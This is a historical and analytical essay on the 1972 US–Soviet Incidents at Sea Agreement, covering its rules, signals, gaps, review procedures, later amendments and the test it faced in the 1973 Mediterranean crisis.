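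Rules like these are easy to obey because a captain knows exactly what to avoid and can pass the order on to a young gunner in one sentence. Neither navy lost much by accepting them, since aiming a gun at a ship one does not intend to shoot has very little military value. A ban on aiming also helps in a crisis. If crews never train their weapons on each other in ordinary times, a crew that sees a turret swing towards it has better reason to take the movement seriously. Before 1972 the same movement was usually just harassment, and a crew that had learned to ignore it might also have ignored a real attack.

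A gun pointed at another ship can be ambiguous, though, because crews have to turn their turrets to test and maintain them. Before turning them, a captain can send the signal UY 10, or UY 11 for missile systems, so that the movement doesn't alarm anyone.

Precise bans cover only what their drafters thought of. Raynova found that the American, British and German agreements with Moscow have no clause on lasers, while all the later agreements of this type forbid using them in ways that could injure a crew or damage equipment. A laser shone at a ship's bridge might count as a powerful light under the 1972 searchlight rule, but that rule does not protect cockpits, so a ship that dazzled a pilot with a laser would not break it. The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with lasers in a separate agreement on dangerous military activities in 1989.

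The requirement to use "the greatest caution and prudence" has the opposite strengths and weaknesses to a minimum distance. It applies to any aircraft, in any weather, whatever it is doing, including things nobody had thought of in 1972. A pilot cannot claim to have complied just by staying outside a set limit.

The vaguer rules can lead to disputes afterwards, when a pilot and a ship's captain describe the same pass. The captain remembers the noise and how small the gap looked, while the pilot remembers being in full control and never pointing the plane's nose at the ship. Both may be honest. A photograph or radar record can establish the height and distance, but not whether they were prudent, and the agreement provides no judge. So the vaguer rules depend much more heavily on officers from the two navies meeting later and gradually working out what each will tolerate.

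Applying many of the rules takes both observation and judgement. Radar can show that a ship passed 400 metres ahead of a formation, but whether it "hindered" the formation depends on what the formation was trying to do. The three-to-five-day warning involves counting days, but somebody first has to decide whether an exercise is dangerous enough to announce.

Of the two kinds of rule, precise bans seem better when the prohibited act is visible and nobody needs to do it. They seem less suited to keeping ships clear of each other, because the safe distance changes with speed, sea state and what the other ship is doing. Any fixed distance would be too large in some conditions and too small in others.

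### A surveillance ship follows a carrier

This encounter is invented, but both navies would recognise it. An American carrier and two destroyers are steaming on the high seas. A Russian intelligence ship is a mile off the carrier's port side, matching its course and speed, recording radio traffic and taking photographs. The Americans dislike this, but the Russian captain has done nothing wrong.

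He wants better pictures, so he sends RT 8 with the number 5, meaning he will approach to 500 metres on the port side. The carrier answers ZL 1. Whether 500 metres is too close is a matter of judgement. It may well be acceptable in calm water with both ships on steady courses, but not if the carrier is about to turn towards him.

At twenty past nine the carrier prepares to launch aircraft. The wind is from the west, so the formation must turn left, straight towards the Russian ship. The carrier sends RU 4 to announce the turn and UY 1 to announce the launch on course 270. UY 1 is compulsory because the ships are in sight of each other. If the carrier started launching without sending it, the Americans would commit the first violation of the day, even if the Russian ship had been annoying them.

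The Russian captain now has to get out of the way, and he has several minutes to do it. He can slow down, let the formation turn in front of him and end up to one side of it, where he can still photograph every launch.

Suppose the surveillance ship turns west instead and stays directly ahead of the carrier. Its captain might argue that the carrier should go round him, because the ordinary rules of the road require an overtaking ship to keep clear. Under INCSEA this is a poor defence. As the one doing the surveillance, he should have acted early, and he may not hinder a ship that is launching aircraft. By staying in front after the carrier told him its course, he has broken the agreement even if nobody comes close to colliding.

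He could also try the manoeuvre that caused so much trouble in the 1960s, going round to the north and coming back from the carrier's starboard side to cross its bow. In a normal crossing, the ship that has the other on its starboard side must give way, which here would be the carrier. But a carrier launching aircraft hoists shapes on its mast to show that it cannot get out of the way, and this one also sends the signal MH 1, a request not to cross ahead. If he keeps coming and the carrier has to turn or stop launching, the violation is plain. If he breaks off at 600 metres and the launch continues, the two sides can dispute whether he remained well clear.

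In a similar incident in the eastern Mediterranean on 17 June 2016, the Russian frigate Yaroslav Mudry interfered with the carrier Harry S. Truman's group during flight operations, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Countering Russia at Sea*.

One of the American destroyers moves between the carrier and the Russian ship. It must still follow the same rules, even though the Russian captain has broken them. It may position itself between the two ships, but if it comes so close to the Russian ship that they risk colliding, the Americans have committed a violation too. If one of its gunners aims a weapon at the Russian bridge, that is also a violation, and any sailor with a camera can record it. Under the agreement, the remedy for the Russian captain's behaviour is a complaint through the naval attachés, which will not help the carrier launch its aircraft that morning.

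An American pilot may circle back to look at a Soviet intelligence ship, but he may not dive at it as if to bomb it or roll his aircraft above its masts. If he flies past level, 150 metres up and slightly to one side, the two sides will probably disagree about whether the pass was reckless, as the Soviets would say, or routine, as the Americans would.

By ten o'clock the last aircraft has taken off. The carrier sends RU 5, the signal for a turn to starboard, and the formation turns back north. The Russian ship sends RT 9 with the number 10, which stands for a distance of 1,000 metres, then crosses behind the formation and returns to its place a mile off the port side.

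## What the agreement left out

INCSEA governs how captains and pilots behave once they meet. It does not limit how many ships either side may build, what weapons those ships carry or where they sail. A Russian intelligence ship could follow an American carrier for a month without breaking the agreement, and the Americans could send a second carrier to the same waters. The agreement also left out submerged submarines, minimum distances and conduct inside a territorial sea. American vessels later collided with Soviet or Russian ones both under water and in territorial waters.

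### Fleets, weapons and patrol areas

Earlier naval agreements had gone much further. *Within and Beyond Naval Confidence-Building* (James Lacy, 1991), a RAND study for the Pentagon, gives several examples. At the Washington and London conferences of 1922 and 1930, the major powers capped the number, tonnage and gun calibre of various classes of warship. The Montreux Convention of 1936 limits the total tonnage that outside navies may keep in the Black Sea at one time.

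Moscow wanted more geographical limits of this kind. In 1963, after American submarines carrying Polaris nuclear missiles arrived in the Mediterranean, it proposed a nuclear-free zone there and in the Middle East. In 1971 Brezhnev proposed making the Mediterranean a "sea of peace", according to the Italian research institute IAI. But the Soviets do not seem to have pressed for such limits in the talks on incidents. The unsettled issues Sonnenfeldt reported after the Moscow round mostly concerned aircraft.

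Naval officers could hardly have negotiated fleet limits by themselves anyway. In *An Approach to Naval Arms Control* (1989), a paper for the US Naval War College, Colin Gray argued that arms control cannot treat navies separately, because they do not decide wars on their own. A government that gave up carriers would want something in return, perhaps in tanks or missiles, and neither navy had those to trade. Gray was sceptical of arms control in general, but this point does not depend on that. *Security at Sea* (1990), a book from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, said that naval forces were still the only forces excluded from East–West arms control efforts, almost two decades after INCSEA.

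### Submarines under water

William D. Smith writes in his encyclopedia entry, *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, that the United States insisted on leaving out rules for encounters between submarines. He gives no reason, but it was probably secrecy. INCSEA works by having captains see each other and signal what they are about to do. An American submarine trailing a Soviet one was trying to stay undetected, and announcing an approach to 500 metres would have revealed it.

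Trailing became more dangerous as Soviet submarines became quieter. In *Preventing Submarine Collisions*, the Russian arms control researcher Eugene Miasnikov explains that a submarine can only listen for its target if it is to stay hidden. If the target makes little more noise than the surrounding ocean, the pursuer can hear it only from very close, and perhaps not at any safe distance. Using open sources, Miasnikov counts about a dozen collisions between submarines since the mid-1960s, the latest in 1992 and 1993.

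In the 1993 collision, the American submarine Grayling hit a Russian submarine carrying nuclear missiles in the Barents Sea and heavily damaged its bow. Miasnikov writes that if they had met ten to twenty seconds later, the impact could have crushed one or more missile compartments and sunk the Russian submarine, and possibly the American one too. He does not think a collision could cause a nuclear launch, because a Russian crew needs an order and codes from a command centre on shore.

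In the early 1990s, Russia proposed an agreement on submarine safety outside territorial waters. Each side would have notified the other of planned submarine deployments in certain zones near submarine bases, and submarines would have had their own rules of the road. The draft did not ban American submarines from these zones, but the US Navy rejected it and, as far as Miasnikov knew, still rejected it about a decade later. Telling the Russians that a submarine was coming would have defeated much of the purpose of sending it, even when the two governments were on friendlier terms.

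### The argument over a number

The Soviet delegation came to the 1971 talks wanting fixed distances, including at least 1,500 metres between an aircraft and the other side's warships. The advantage of a fixed distance is that everyone knows it beforehand, so a pilot does not have to guess what the other side will consider prudent. A radar record can also show afterwards whether he complied.

An agreed minimum distance could also help a captain decide whether he is under attack. Moss points out in his article for the U.S. Naval Institute that American rules of engagement oblige commanders to defend their ships against demonstrated hostile intent. Intent is hard to judge when a jet is approaching at deck height, but a pilot who stayed outside an agreed limit would be showing that he meant no harm. Moss, writing in 2017, thinks technology has strengthened the case for a limit since 1972, because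 crews can now watch each other from farther away, measure distances easily with radar and satellite navigation, and record violations on video.

The Americans answered that ships and aircraft should follow the rules of the road, which assign duties according to the situation. A fixed distance gives very different amounts of warning at different speeds. At 500 knots, a jet covers 1,500 metres in about six seconds, which gives a captain very little time to work out what the pilot intends. A destroyer moving at 30 knots takes more than a minute and a half. A distance large enough to be useful against fast jets would push slow reconnaissance aircraft too far away to see much, at least with the cameras of 1972.

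A captain could also exploit a fixed minimum distance. If every warship were entitled to 1,000 metres of clear water, a small spy ship could steam towards a carrier and complain that the carrier had come too close. To settle the complaint, the two navies would have to decide which ship should have moved, and they would again be arguing about the collision regulations.

The United States also worried that a circle of protected water around a warship, though a small restriction on the freedom of the high seas, might lead to others. Lacy argues that drawing lines in the oceans generally favours the weaker naval power, which at the time was the Soviet Union.

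The delegations postponed the question of fixed distances. Article X of INCSEA created a committee to consider whether they would be workable between ships, between aircraft, and between ships and aircraft. The committee was to meet within six months of the signing and report to the first annual review. This let the Soviets say that their proposal was still alive, though the Americans had promised only to study it. The two sides never agreed on distances.

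Russia has kept asking for a distance limit. In 2016 Admiral Vladimir Komoyedov, who chaired the defence committee of the Russian parliament, complained that INCSEA did not specify how close the two sides could come. By then Russian pilots were flying some of the closest passes themselves. Moss reports that in February 2017 a Russian Su-24 attack aircraft flew within 200 yards of the American destroyer Porter at more than 500 knots. The 1,500-metre limit the Soviets had proposed would have prohibited that pass. Moss suggests that the United States reconsider its position on distance limits for encounters between aircraft and for aircraft approaching ships.

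A fixed minimum distance seems right for aircraft approaching ships, since a ship cannot get out of a jet's way and the pilot rarely needs to be so near. The case for fixed distances between ships is much weaker. It is unclear how much a fixed distance would change pilots' behavior. INCSEA already requires pilots to take great care near ships, and a pilot who deliberately ignores that rule might ignore a distance too, though he would find the violation harder to deny afterwards.

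### The Black Sea, February 1988

INCSEA does not cover the territorial sea. The U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021) includes the words "waters outside the limits of the territorial sea" in the agreement's name. Within the territorial sea, foreign ships have a right of innocent passage, meaning they may pass through without permission as long as they do not threaten the coastal state's peace or security. Governments disagree about what counts as innocent and whether warships have this right.

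The United States and the Soviet Union both hardened their positions around 1980. President Carter began a programme in 1979 to challenge maritime claims that Washington considered excessive, and in 1982 the Soviet Union adopted laws that recognised no right of innocent passage through its territorial waters in the Black Sea, according to CNAS's *Freedom of Navigation in an Era of Great-Power Competition* (2019). The American programme sends warships through the disputed waters. Lacy notes that the Navy has also challenged allies' claims this way.

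On 12 February 1988 the cruiser Yorktown and the destroyer Caron entered Soviet territorial waters off Crimea. Soviet ships warned them by radio to leave and said they had orders to strike the American ships if necessary. The Americans kept going. The Soviet frigate Bezzavetny then steered into Yorktown's side, and a smaller Soviet ship, SKR-6, hit Caron. The damage was minor, and both American ships completed their passage.

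When the destroyer Walker collided with two Soviet ships in 1967, each side could wonder whether the other captain had misjudged a turn. Off Crimea, the Soviets collided on purpose. Their captains announced what they would do and did it, and the Americans knew what they were risking. Better signals or more careful ship handling would not have helped.

The two governments disagreed about whether the American ships had a right to be there. The United States would have seemed to accept the Soviet law if Yorktown had turned away, and Moscow would have seemed to give the law up by letting the ship pass. They could also have argued about whether the passage was innocent. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* points out that the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lists collecting intelligence, separately from threatening force, among the activities that can make a passage not innocent. Naval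 officers reviewing the collisions could not have answered questions like these for their governments.

### Two repairs in 1989

Diplomats dealt with the legal dispute on 23 September 1989, when the American Secretary of State, James Baker, and the Soviet Foreign Minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, signed a joint interpretation of the rules on innocent passage. They agreed that all ships, including warships, have the right of innocent passage whatever their cargo, weapons or means of propulsion, and need not ask permission or give notice, which was the main American demand.

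In return, the coastal state got a procedure for challenging a ship's passage. If it doubts that the passage is innocent, it must tell the crew why and give them a chance to explain or change the ship's behaviour. If a warship breaks the coastal state's laws and ignores a request to comply, the coastal state may require it to leave at once. The governments then settle any remaining dispute through diplomatic channels. Under this procedure, the Soviet captains off Crimea would have had to state their objection and hear the reply.

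Moscow had its own reasons to accept, since the Soviet Navy operated worldwide by then and benefited from free passage along other countries' coasts. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, which opposes a similar accord with China, treats this shared interest in free navigation as a major difference between the two cases.

Three months earlier, on 12 June 1989, the two countries' highest-ranking officers had signed a separate accord in Moscow, the *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1990). It took effect on 1 January 1990 and covers four kinds of peacetime activity, on land as well as at sea and in the air.

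| Dangerous activity | What the forces must do |
|---|---|
| Entering the other side's territory by mistake or because of an emergency | Try to make contact, consider the other side's instructions, and either leave or go to a place it designates |
| Using a laser that could injure people or damage equipment | Try to warn the other side first, and stop if the laser could in fact do harm |
| Hampering the other side's forces in a "special caution area" | Stay in contact there and take any other precautions the two sides agree on |
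| Interfering with command and control networks in a harmful way | Stop quickly after establishing that their own activity is the cause |

If a crew lands in the wrong country, its hosts must look after it, help it repair its equipment so that it can go home, and let it contact its defence attaché. The two sides meet every year in a Joint Military Commission, and ships use the special signals that the navies developed under INCSEA. The agreement also covers the US Coast Guard and the Soviet Border Troops.

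The obligations are weaker than they look. A crew that complains about a laser or interference has to rely on the other side to investigate itself. A special caution area exists only if both governments want one, and either can end it.

The agreement would not have helped Yorktown either. It covers only accidental or forced entries into territory, and the Americans had gone in deliberately. In an attached agreed statement, the two officers confirmed that the agreement did not affect warships' right to innocent passage. They left that question to the foreign ministers.

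### Why the US Navy accepted so little else

From 1986 the Soviet Union proposed a series of naval limits, including the withdrawal of both fleets from some sea areas, advance notice of exercises, and sanctuaries where nobody would hunt its missile submarines. At a 35-nation conference in Vienna in March 1989, the Soviet side proposed limits on the size, frequency and length of naval exercises around Europe, along with a multilateral agreement on incidents at sea. The Americans rejected nearly all of this, although, as Lacy points out, they had suggested INCSEA themselves.

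Lacy reports two main American objections. The United States depended on the sea to reach its allies across two oceans, whereas the Soviet Union could reach most of its allies by land, so equal limits would have hurt the United States more. American officials also thought the Soviet proposals targeted what the US Navy did best and left alone Soviet strengths such as attack submarines. Since the Soviets never made clear where their demands would stop, American officials feared that agreeing to anything would invite more demands.

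Lacy writes that a clear-headed Soviet planner might conclude that a proposal had a better chance if it dealt directly with a security problem, set no precedent on freedom of navigation, was simple to carry out and check, and required neither side to change much of what it did. INCSEA fits this description well. For example, it banned aiming guns at passing ships but did not keep carriers out of the Mediterranean.

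A member of the Soviet General Staff complained, reasonably, that it was unfair to ask the Soviets to give up their advantage on land while the Americans kept theirs at sea. Lacy considered a trade in which both countries would cut their attack submarines to perhaps 50 or 60, from at least 260 for the Soviets and 92 for the Americans. He acknowledged that both navies would resist.

### Was the narrow scope worth it?

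The Americans would probably not have signed an agreement that set fixed distances or covered submarines. The US Navy rejected fairly mild submarine rules after the Cold War, so it would hardly have accepted them in 1972. If the Soviets had insisted on either, there would probably have been no agreement, and crews would have gone on aiming guns at each other.

The two navies mostly gave up what they could easily do without. The agreement did not stop them from following missile submarines, which had great military value, at least to the Americans. Officers who draft the rules for their own work tend to protect the parts they value most, including some dangerous ones.

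INCSEA did nothing to prevent submarine collisions, which can kill two crews and damage a nuclear reactor. It is less clear that such a collision could start a war, because neither crew is likely to know at once what it has hit, and the governments can keep the matter quiet. On the surface, a gunner who thinks a bomber is attacking may fire within seconds, with other ships watching. If the aim was to prevent a war, the negotiators probably regulated the right encounters.

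A better criticism is that the two governments were slow to fill the gaps. They extended some protection to civilian ships within a year, but settled the question of innocent passage only after the collisions off Crimea. The US Navy did not accept the Russian proposal on submarines even after the collisions of 1992 and 1993.

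## How complaints are made and reviewed

Under INCSEA, a captain has nobody to appeal to during an encounter. If he thinks the other side has broken the rules, he can signal, keep clear and collect evidence. The complaint is then reviewed ashore over weeks or months, mostly between naval officers. Article VII requires each side to tell the other about collisions, incidents that cause damage and "other incidents at sea", as quoted by Raynova. Article IX requires them to meet at least once a year to review how the agreement is working.

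### Harlan County, spring 1980

In spring 1980 the US Navy sent a landing ship, Harlan County, to the Barents Sea to watch Soviet anti-submarine exercises. Winkler reports that the United States counted six violations by Soviet ships and aircraft between 11 and 18 April. Navy officials in Washington protested to the Soviet naval attaché, Rear Admiral Sakulkin. Two more incidents followed, on 20 and 26 April, so the protest does not seem to have worked quickly.

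The officials followed the procedure in the agreement, under which the US Navy informs the Soviet attaché in Washington and the Soviet Navy informs the American attaché in Moscow. Some later accounts reverse this and say the attaché carried his own navy's complaint to the navy that offended. Practice may not have followed the text strictly. In either case, a naval officer takes the complaint to a naval headquarters, and neither foreign ministry has to decide whether to turn it into a diplomatic protest. Before the agreement, complaints about the Walker collisions had gone through diplomats.

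The next annual review was due to open in Moscow on 12 May. Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the US Navy, considered postponing it, but a legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, argued that the Soviets might then claim that the Americans had breached the agreement and that the two sides would have to renegotiate it. The review was also where each navy could seek redress for violations, so the US Navy, which had eight new complaints, had good reason to attend. Cifrino won the argument, and the delegation flew to Moscow to discuss Harlan County. Winkler does not report how the Soviets answered.

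### How an encounter gets into the file

Someone on the ship has to report the encounter, and someone ashore has to decide that it matters, before an attaché hears about it. The U.S. Navy's instruction *United States and Russian Federation Incidents at Sea Including Dangerous Military Activities* (2021), which also reissued the list of signals, sets out the American procedure. It keeps INCSEA matters separate from the Pentagon's publicity rules and from the other official channels to Moscow, such as those run by the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the State Department.

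A year later the Navy found that its crews were not reporting enough. The U.S. Navy's *Update to Navy-Wide OPTASK Visual Information* (2022), a message to the whole fleet, reminded them that they had fifteen days to report a violation. Many encounters with Russian ships and aircraft already produced a "visual information" report, with photographs and video. The message added a requirement that regional naval commands check every such report against INCSEA and state whether a violation had occurred. The staff of the Chief of Naval Operations in Washington then evaluates the cases before the annual review.

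According to the message, violations can be missed because the Navy judges encounters for "visual information" purposes by whether they were safe and professional, and an encounter can be both and still break the agreement. For example, a Russian ship that briefly trains a gun on a destroyer half a mile away in calm water may endanger nobody, but it has simulated an attack. Less often, a violation leaves nothing to photograph, as when an aircraft simulates an attack from beyond visual range. Commands in doubt must report the event as a violation and let Washington decide.

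The Navy wanted fuller reporting partly because, according to the message, missing reports "constrain" the American position at the review and fuller ones help to maintain an "information balance" with the Russians. The review is therefore partly a bargaining session, in which a delegation with few reports has to listen to complaints and can make few of its own. That could tempt a navy to report marginal cases, but the other side has usually recorded the same encounters and can dispute them.

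### The first review, May 1973

The two governments had a year from the signing to hold their first review, which opened in Washington on 14 May 1973, shortly before the deadline. In *Trust Began with a Lie*, Winkler quotes the instructions that Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel, the head of the American delegation, gave his team. Weinel told them not to posture, brag or look down on the Russians, to listen as much as they talked, and to accept that the Russians might be right. They were also to be "absolutely, completely honest" and to take no interest in secrets. He said he did not care if the Soviets were building seventeen aircraft carriers.

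The order about secrets was probably the most useful. Both navies constantly gathered intelligence on each other, and a Soviet officer who suspected the Americans of doing it at the meetings would have had good reason not to discuss how his ships and pilots operated.

Weinel broke his own rule about honesty the next morning. The Soviet delegation's luggage had missed a connection in New York. Weinel met his counterpart, Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev, first deputy chief of the Soviet Navy's main staff, at the Washington Hilton. Alekseyev was still in the previous day's clothes and demanded to know where his luggage was. Weinel replied that the Americans were still searching it because there was more than they had expected, but that they should be done by about ten. Weinel later said he never understood why he had told this lie. Alekseyev calmly ordered ham, eggs, potatoes and coffee, and for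 the rest of the visit told people what an honest man Weinel was.

When Weinel arrived in Moscow for the following year's review, he noticed the Soviet reception party looking at their watches. His luggage appeared in a little over four minutes, and Alekseyev proudly told him he could collect it.

The story comes from Weinel, and there is no Soviet account to check it against. It is weak evidence that trust made the reviews work, but it suggests that Alekseyev expected his hosts to search his bags and was impressed that one of them admitted it.

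The first review did have a concrete result, the protocol on civilian ships. Winkler credits the review for it, while the Federation of American Scientists credits the committee on fixed distances. Both are probably right, since the committee reported to the review and could have prepared the protocol before Alekseyev arrived. The two sides signed it eight days after the review opened, which would have been very quick if they had only started drafting it then.

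### What changed afterwards

John Lehman, President Reagan's Navy Secretary, described a complaint from each side at a news conference in 1983, three weeks after that year's review. When a type of Soviet harassment began to look like a pattern, he said, the Americans raised it at the next annual meeting, "and those practices stopped." The Soviets objected to the way American pilots joined up with Soviet bombers that flew out to practise against American exercises. The two sides discussed it, and the US Navy changed its procedures.

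Lehman did not name the Soviet practices that stopped, and he was speaking for one of the two navies that ran the agreement. But he volunteered, with no obvious need to, that his own navy had changed its behavior because of a Soviet complaint. Both his examples concern habits. A yearly meeting is too slow to deal with a single near miss while it is still dangerous, but it can deal with habits, which take months to show up in the reports anyway and which headquarters can end with one order to the fleet.

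Delegations could also use the review to complain about something INCSEA did not cover. In the summer of 1988, some months after the collisions off Crimea, a Soviet admiral told the American delegation that such operations were "unnecessarily provocative". According to McKinney's review of *Incidents at Sea*, Vice Admiral Henry Mustin, who led the Americans, agreed and recommended that the United States back off. Mustin could not concede anything about innocent passage, but he could report the Soviet objection at home and support it, and McKinney writes that the United States then backed off.

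Reviews sometimes lead to changes in the rules. *Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (Kulesa, Frear and Raynova, 2016) describes how Britain and Russia revised their own 1986 agreement, which closely follows the US–Soviet one. They began a review in 2000, and the changes took effect in 2002. The new text clarified and extended the ban on simulated attacks, prohibited interference with communications, and added procedures for small craft and landings from the sea. Another update, begun in 2014, was still waiting for approval from both sides in 2016.

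Winkler regards the attaché channel and the annual reviews as essential to the agreement's durability. A comparison with the 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities supports his view of the reviews. The 1989 agreement's commission was also supposed to meet every year, but Kulesa and colleagues understood in 2016 that it had met only twice. The INCSEA delegations had met in both 2015 and 2016. Workload may explain most of the difference. American and Russian ships and aircraft meet almost routinely, so the delegations always have something to discuss, whereas soldiers rarely stray into the other country by accident.

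### Files for two navies only

According to Winkler's 2023 article for the U.S. Naval Institute, the staff of the Chief of Naval Operations used a rubber stamp reading FOR US-USSR EYES ONLY on papers for the annual review. The two governments could read these papers, but no one else could, including the American public. Sharing them with the Soviets made some sense, because their ships and aircraft had been at the incidents, so they already knew what had happened.

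Before 1972, the New York Times, the Washington Post and Pravda often carried accusations about incidents at sea. Once a government has accused another in a newspaper, both sides find it hard to back down. After the Walker collisions, for example, Gorshkov's statements to Izvestia ruled out any mistake by a Soviet captain.

Peter Schoette, an American diplomat who attended two reviews in the mid-1980s, recalled a Soviet admiral admitting in private that a Soviet pilot had violated the agreement and saying that the pilot would be punished. Schoette called this unheard of in the history of arms control talks. He is the only witness cited for the admission, and nobody outside the Soviet Navy could check whether the pilot was punished. The admission was still valuable because the Americans learned from it that Moscow had not ordered the flight, which is what a navy most needs to know when deciding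 how to respond.

The same secrecy can also hide misconduct from people entitled to know about it. The US Congress funds the Navy but never voted on INCSEA. If American pilots repeatedly broke the rules, the evidence would be in files that only the two navies read, and both would have reasons to keep it there. Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether the reviews achieve anything. When the US Navy announced the Moscow review of 25 May 2021, it said that the consultations addressed the past year's aircraft intercepts and ship encounters. It did not say how many violations either side had alleged, whether anyone had accepted blame or what would change.

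Defenders of the secrecy can reply that publicity would stop admirals from admitting fault. An admiral who expects his words to appear in the press will defend his pilot, as his government will require, and the other side will learn nothing about what went wrong. Winkler makes this point about a Chinese fighter's close approach to an American bomber. The incident got so much publicity that he thinks a Chinese admiral would be unlikely ever to admit to bad flying in a similar case.

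Russia's behaviour in 2016 partly supports both sides of the argument about publicity. That April, Russian jets flew very close to the American destroyer Donald Cook in the Baltic. The Americans released photographs and video, and the Secretary of State, John Kerry, warned that the ship could have shot the aircraft down. Some of the experts whom Kulesa and colleagues interviewed thought that such "naming and shaming" might undermine the military channels, and the Russian defence ministry kept denying that its pilots had done anything dangerous. In mid-2016, however, Moscow stopped dismissing the whole problem and began making proposals, including some to update INCSEA's signals and communication channels. Kulesa and colleagues suggest that the wave of foreign criticism may have been one reason.

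There are strong reasons to keep secret what officers say about a particular pilot or captain, but much weaker reasons to keep secret the total number of complaints. The two navies could publish the number of complaints of each type a year or two late, or brief a legislative committee in private, without exposing anyone who had been frank. Even old totals could provoke accusations, since one side would usually look worse, but that risk seems worth taking to let outsiders see whether the agreement works.

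### Why either side complies

INCSEA has no inspectors, court or penalties for violations. Each navy can monitor the other during normal operations, because harassment requires a victim who is present and notices it. A pilot who buzzes a destroyer, for example, does so in front of a few hundred people with cameras. Arms control agreements, by contrast, need a way to find what the other side has hidden, such as missiles in a shed.

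The injured navy can also retaliate in kind. INCSEA gives it no right to, but its rival knows that it could, and both remember the trouble this caused in the 1960s. Retaliation is a risky way to enforce safety rules because it is itself dangerous behaviour, and much of what INCSEA was meant to stop came from crews who thought they were only answering a provocation. A complaint lets a navy first find out whether it is dealing with one reckless pilot or a new policy. The threat of retaliation also works best when both fleets are about equally exposed, since a navy that mostly stays near home offers fewer targets.

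Officers' standing also matters, and it seems to have mattered a good deal to the Soviets. Captain Edward Melanson, a veteran of the American delegation, thought the Americans saw INCSEA as a technical agreement, while the Soviet Navy valued it politically because dealing directly with the US Navy set the Soviet Navy apart from the other Soviet services. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* points out that the Red Army had no such relationship with its American counterpart. A Soviet admiral who let the reviews collapse would have lost something his service prized. Melanson said this political value was why the Soviets were so conciliatory at the 1984 review, after the US Navy had protested about harassment in the Sea of Japan.

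A captain or pilot feels the pressure more directly, because the complaint goes to the headquarters that decides his next job. This only helps if his superiors disapprove of what he did. When they ordered it, as Soviet commanders did off Crimea in 1988, obeying is good for his career and headquarters learns nothing new from the complaint.

### How the agreement can end

Under Article VIII, INCSEA runs for three years and then renews automatically every three years. Either government can end it by giving six months' written notice.

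Automatic renewal spared both governments some awkward decisions. One term ended in May 1981, seventeen months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and another in May 1984, less than nine months after the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner. If renewal had required signatures, an American president would have had to sign a friendly document with Moscow both times. Because of the notice period, a government cannot lawfully leave the agreement immediately during a crisis, but it can stop attending the reviews. Moss mentions gaps of several years between reviews in his article for the U.S. Naval Institute, and the agreement stayed in force through them.

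The possibility of termination can also discourage complaints, as Norway has found under its own 1989 agreement with Russia. Norwegian officials told Kulesa and colleagues that the two sides disagreed at their reviews about how serious various encounters had been. Russian officials had reportedly said that a genuinely dangerous incident would mean the agreement had failed and was no longer in operation. The Norwegians thought the agreement was meant to handle dangerous incidents, but they worried that Moscow might revoke it if they insisted on calling some Russian actions dangerous. The United States can probably press its complaints harder, because Russia particularly values its agreements with the American and British navies, which it meets often and takes seriously.

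## The agreement in crises, from 1973 to the war in Ukraine

INCSEA was less than seventeen months old when a war in the Middle East drew the American and Soviet fleets into a standoff. *A Tale of Two Fleets* (Goldstein and Zhukov, 2004) calls the standoff the most severe maritime crisis of the Cold War.

### The Mediterranean, October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. The Soviet Union armed both of them, the United States was soon flying weapons to Israel, and each superpower had a fleet in the Mediterranean. Abraham Rabinovich, who has written histories of the war, reports in the Jerusalem Post that the Soviet squadron grew from 52 vessels to 97 by late October, including 23 submarines, while the American Sixth Fleet grew from 48 to 60. This build-up did not break INCSEA, which doesn't limit how many ships either side can send.

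Both fleets had reasons to shoot first. The Soviet ships had no air cover, and their officers expected American carrier aircraft to sink nearly all the ships, so they planned to hit the carriers with everything they had before the aircraft could take off. Captain Yevgenii Semenov, a chief of staff of the squadron, wrote in his private journal, "We are kamikazes." American aircraft constantly watched the Soviet missile ships and were to attack if a launch looked imminent. Vice Admiral Daniel Murphy, who commanded the Sixth Fleet, could decide for himself whether a launcher moving into firing position justified an attack. He told Rabinovich a decade later that he would have had no time to consult Washington, and that he had put the chance of a Soviet first strike at 40 percent.

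In these conditions the Soviets broke the rule against aiming weapons. Their ships followed the American ones so aggressively that Murphy sent a semaphore message to the Soviet commander, Admiral Volobuyev, asking him to respect the agreement and stop pointing guns and missiles. The State Department sent a similar note to the Soviet Foreign Ministry. Volobuyev's superiors ordered him to comply, and he did so briefly.

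Neither message went through the naval attachés, at least in Rabinovich's account. That channel is suited to incidents that can be discussed weeks later, but Murphy needed an answer much sooner.

The rule against aiming had a weakness that peacetime encounters had not exposed. It prohibits simulated attacks, so it was written for crews that do not mean to fire. In October 1973 some Soviet crews may have been aiming because they thought they would soon have to fire. A captain who kept his launchers pointed away was giving up seconds he might need, and an order from Moscow could not change that. The rule would also have been most useful then, since a moving launcher might have led Murphy to attack.

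The rule also no longer fully covered the weapons in use. Soviet missiles could hit a ship up to 250 miles away. By late October, some of the ships trailing the American carriers could guide missiles fired by other ships from beyond the horizon. Such a ship could keep a safe distance, send the correct signals and point nothing at anyone while helping to target the carrier.

The agreement also did not cover the forces of third countries. Six days into the war, Israeli boats firing at the Syrian port of Tartus accidentally sank a Soviet freighter, the Ilya Mechnikov. Soviet warships then began escorting merchant ships to Syria, and at least one warship fired at Israeli jets. A clash between the Soviet and Israeli navies could have drawn in the Sixth Fleet without either superpower breaking the agreement.

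The worst days came after the fighting on land had mostly stopped and an Egyptian army was surrounded in the Sinai. Brezhnev warned that Moscow might intervene alone, and Washington put its forces worldwide on alert. On 30 October Semenov wrote that everyone was waiting only for a signal. Under heavy American pressure, Israel let supplies through to the trapped army, and the ceasefire took hold. The fleets then slowly dispersed.

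In his dissertation, *Cold War at sea*, Winkler concludes that INCSEA passed its first major test in this war. That seems too generous. The fleets did not fire on each other, but the ceasefire probably did much more than the agreement to prevent it. The agreement did help, because it gave Murphy a specific, written promise to point to. Moscow accepted that the promise still applied in a crisis, and Soviet ships briefly stopped aiming their weapons at his.

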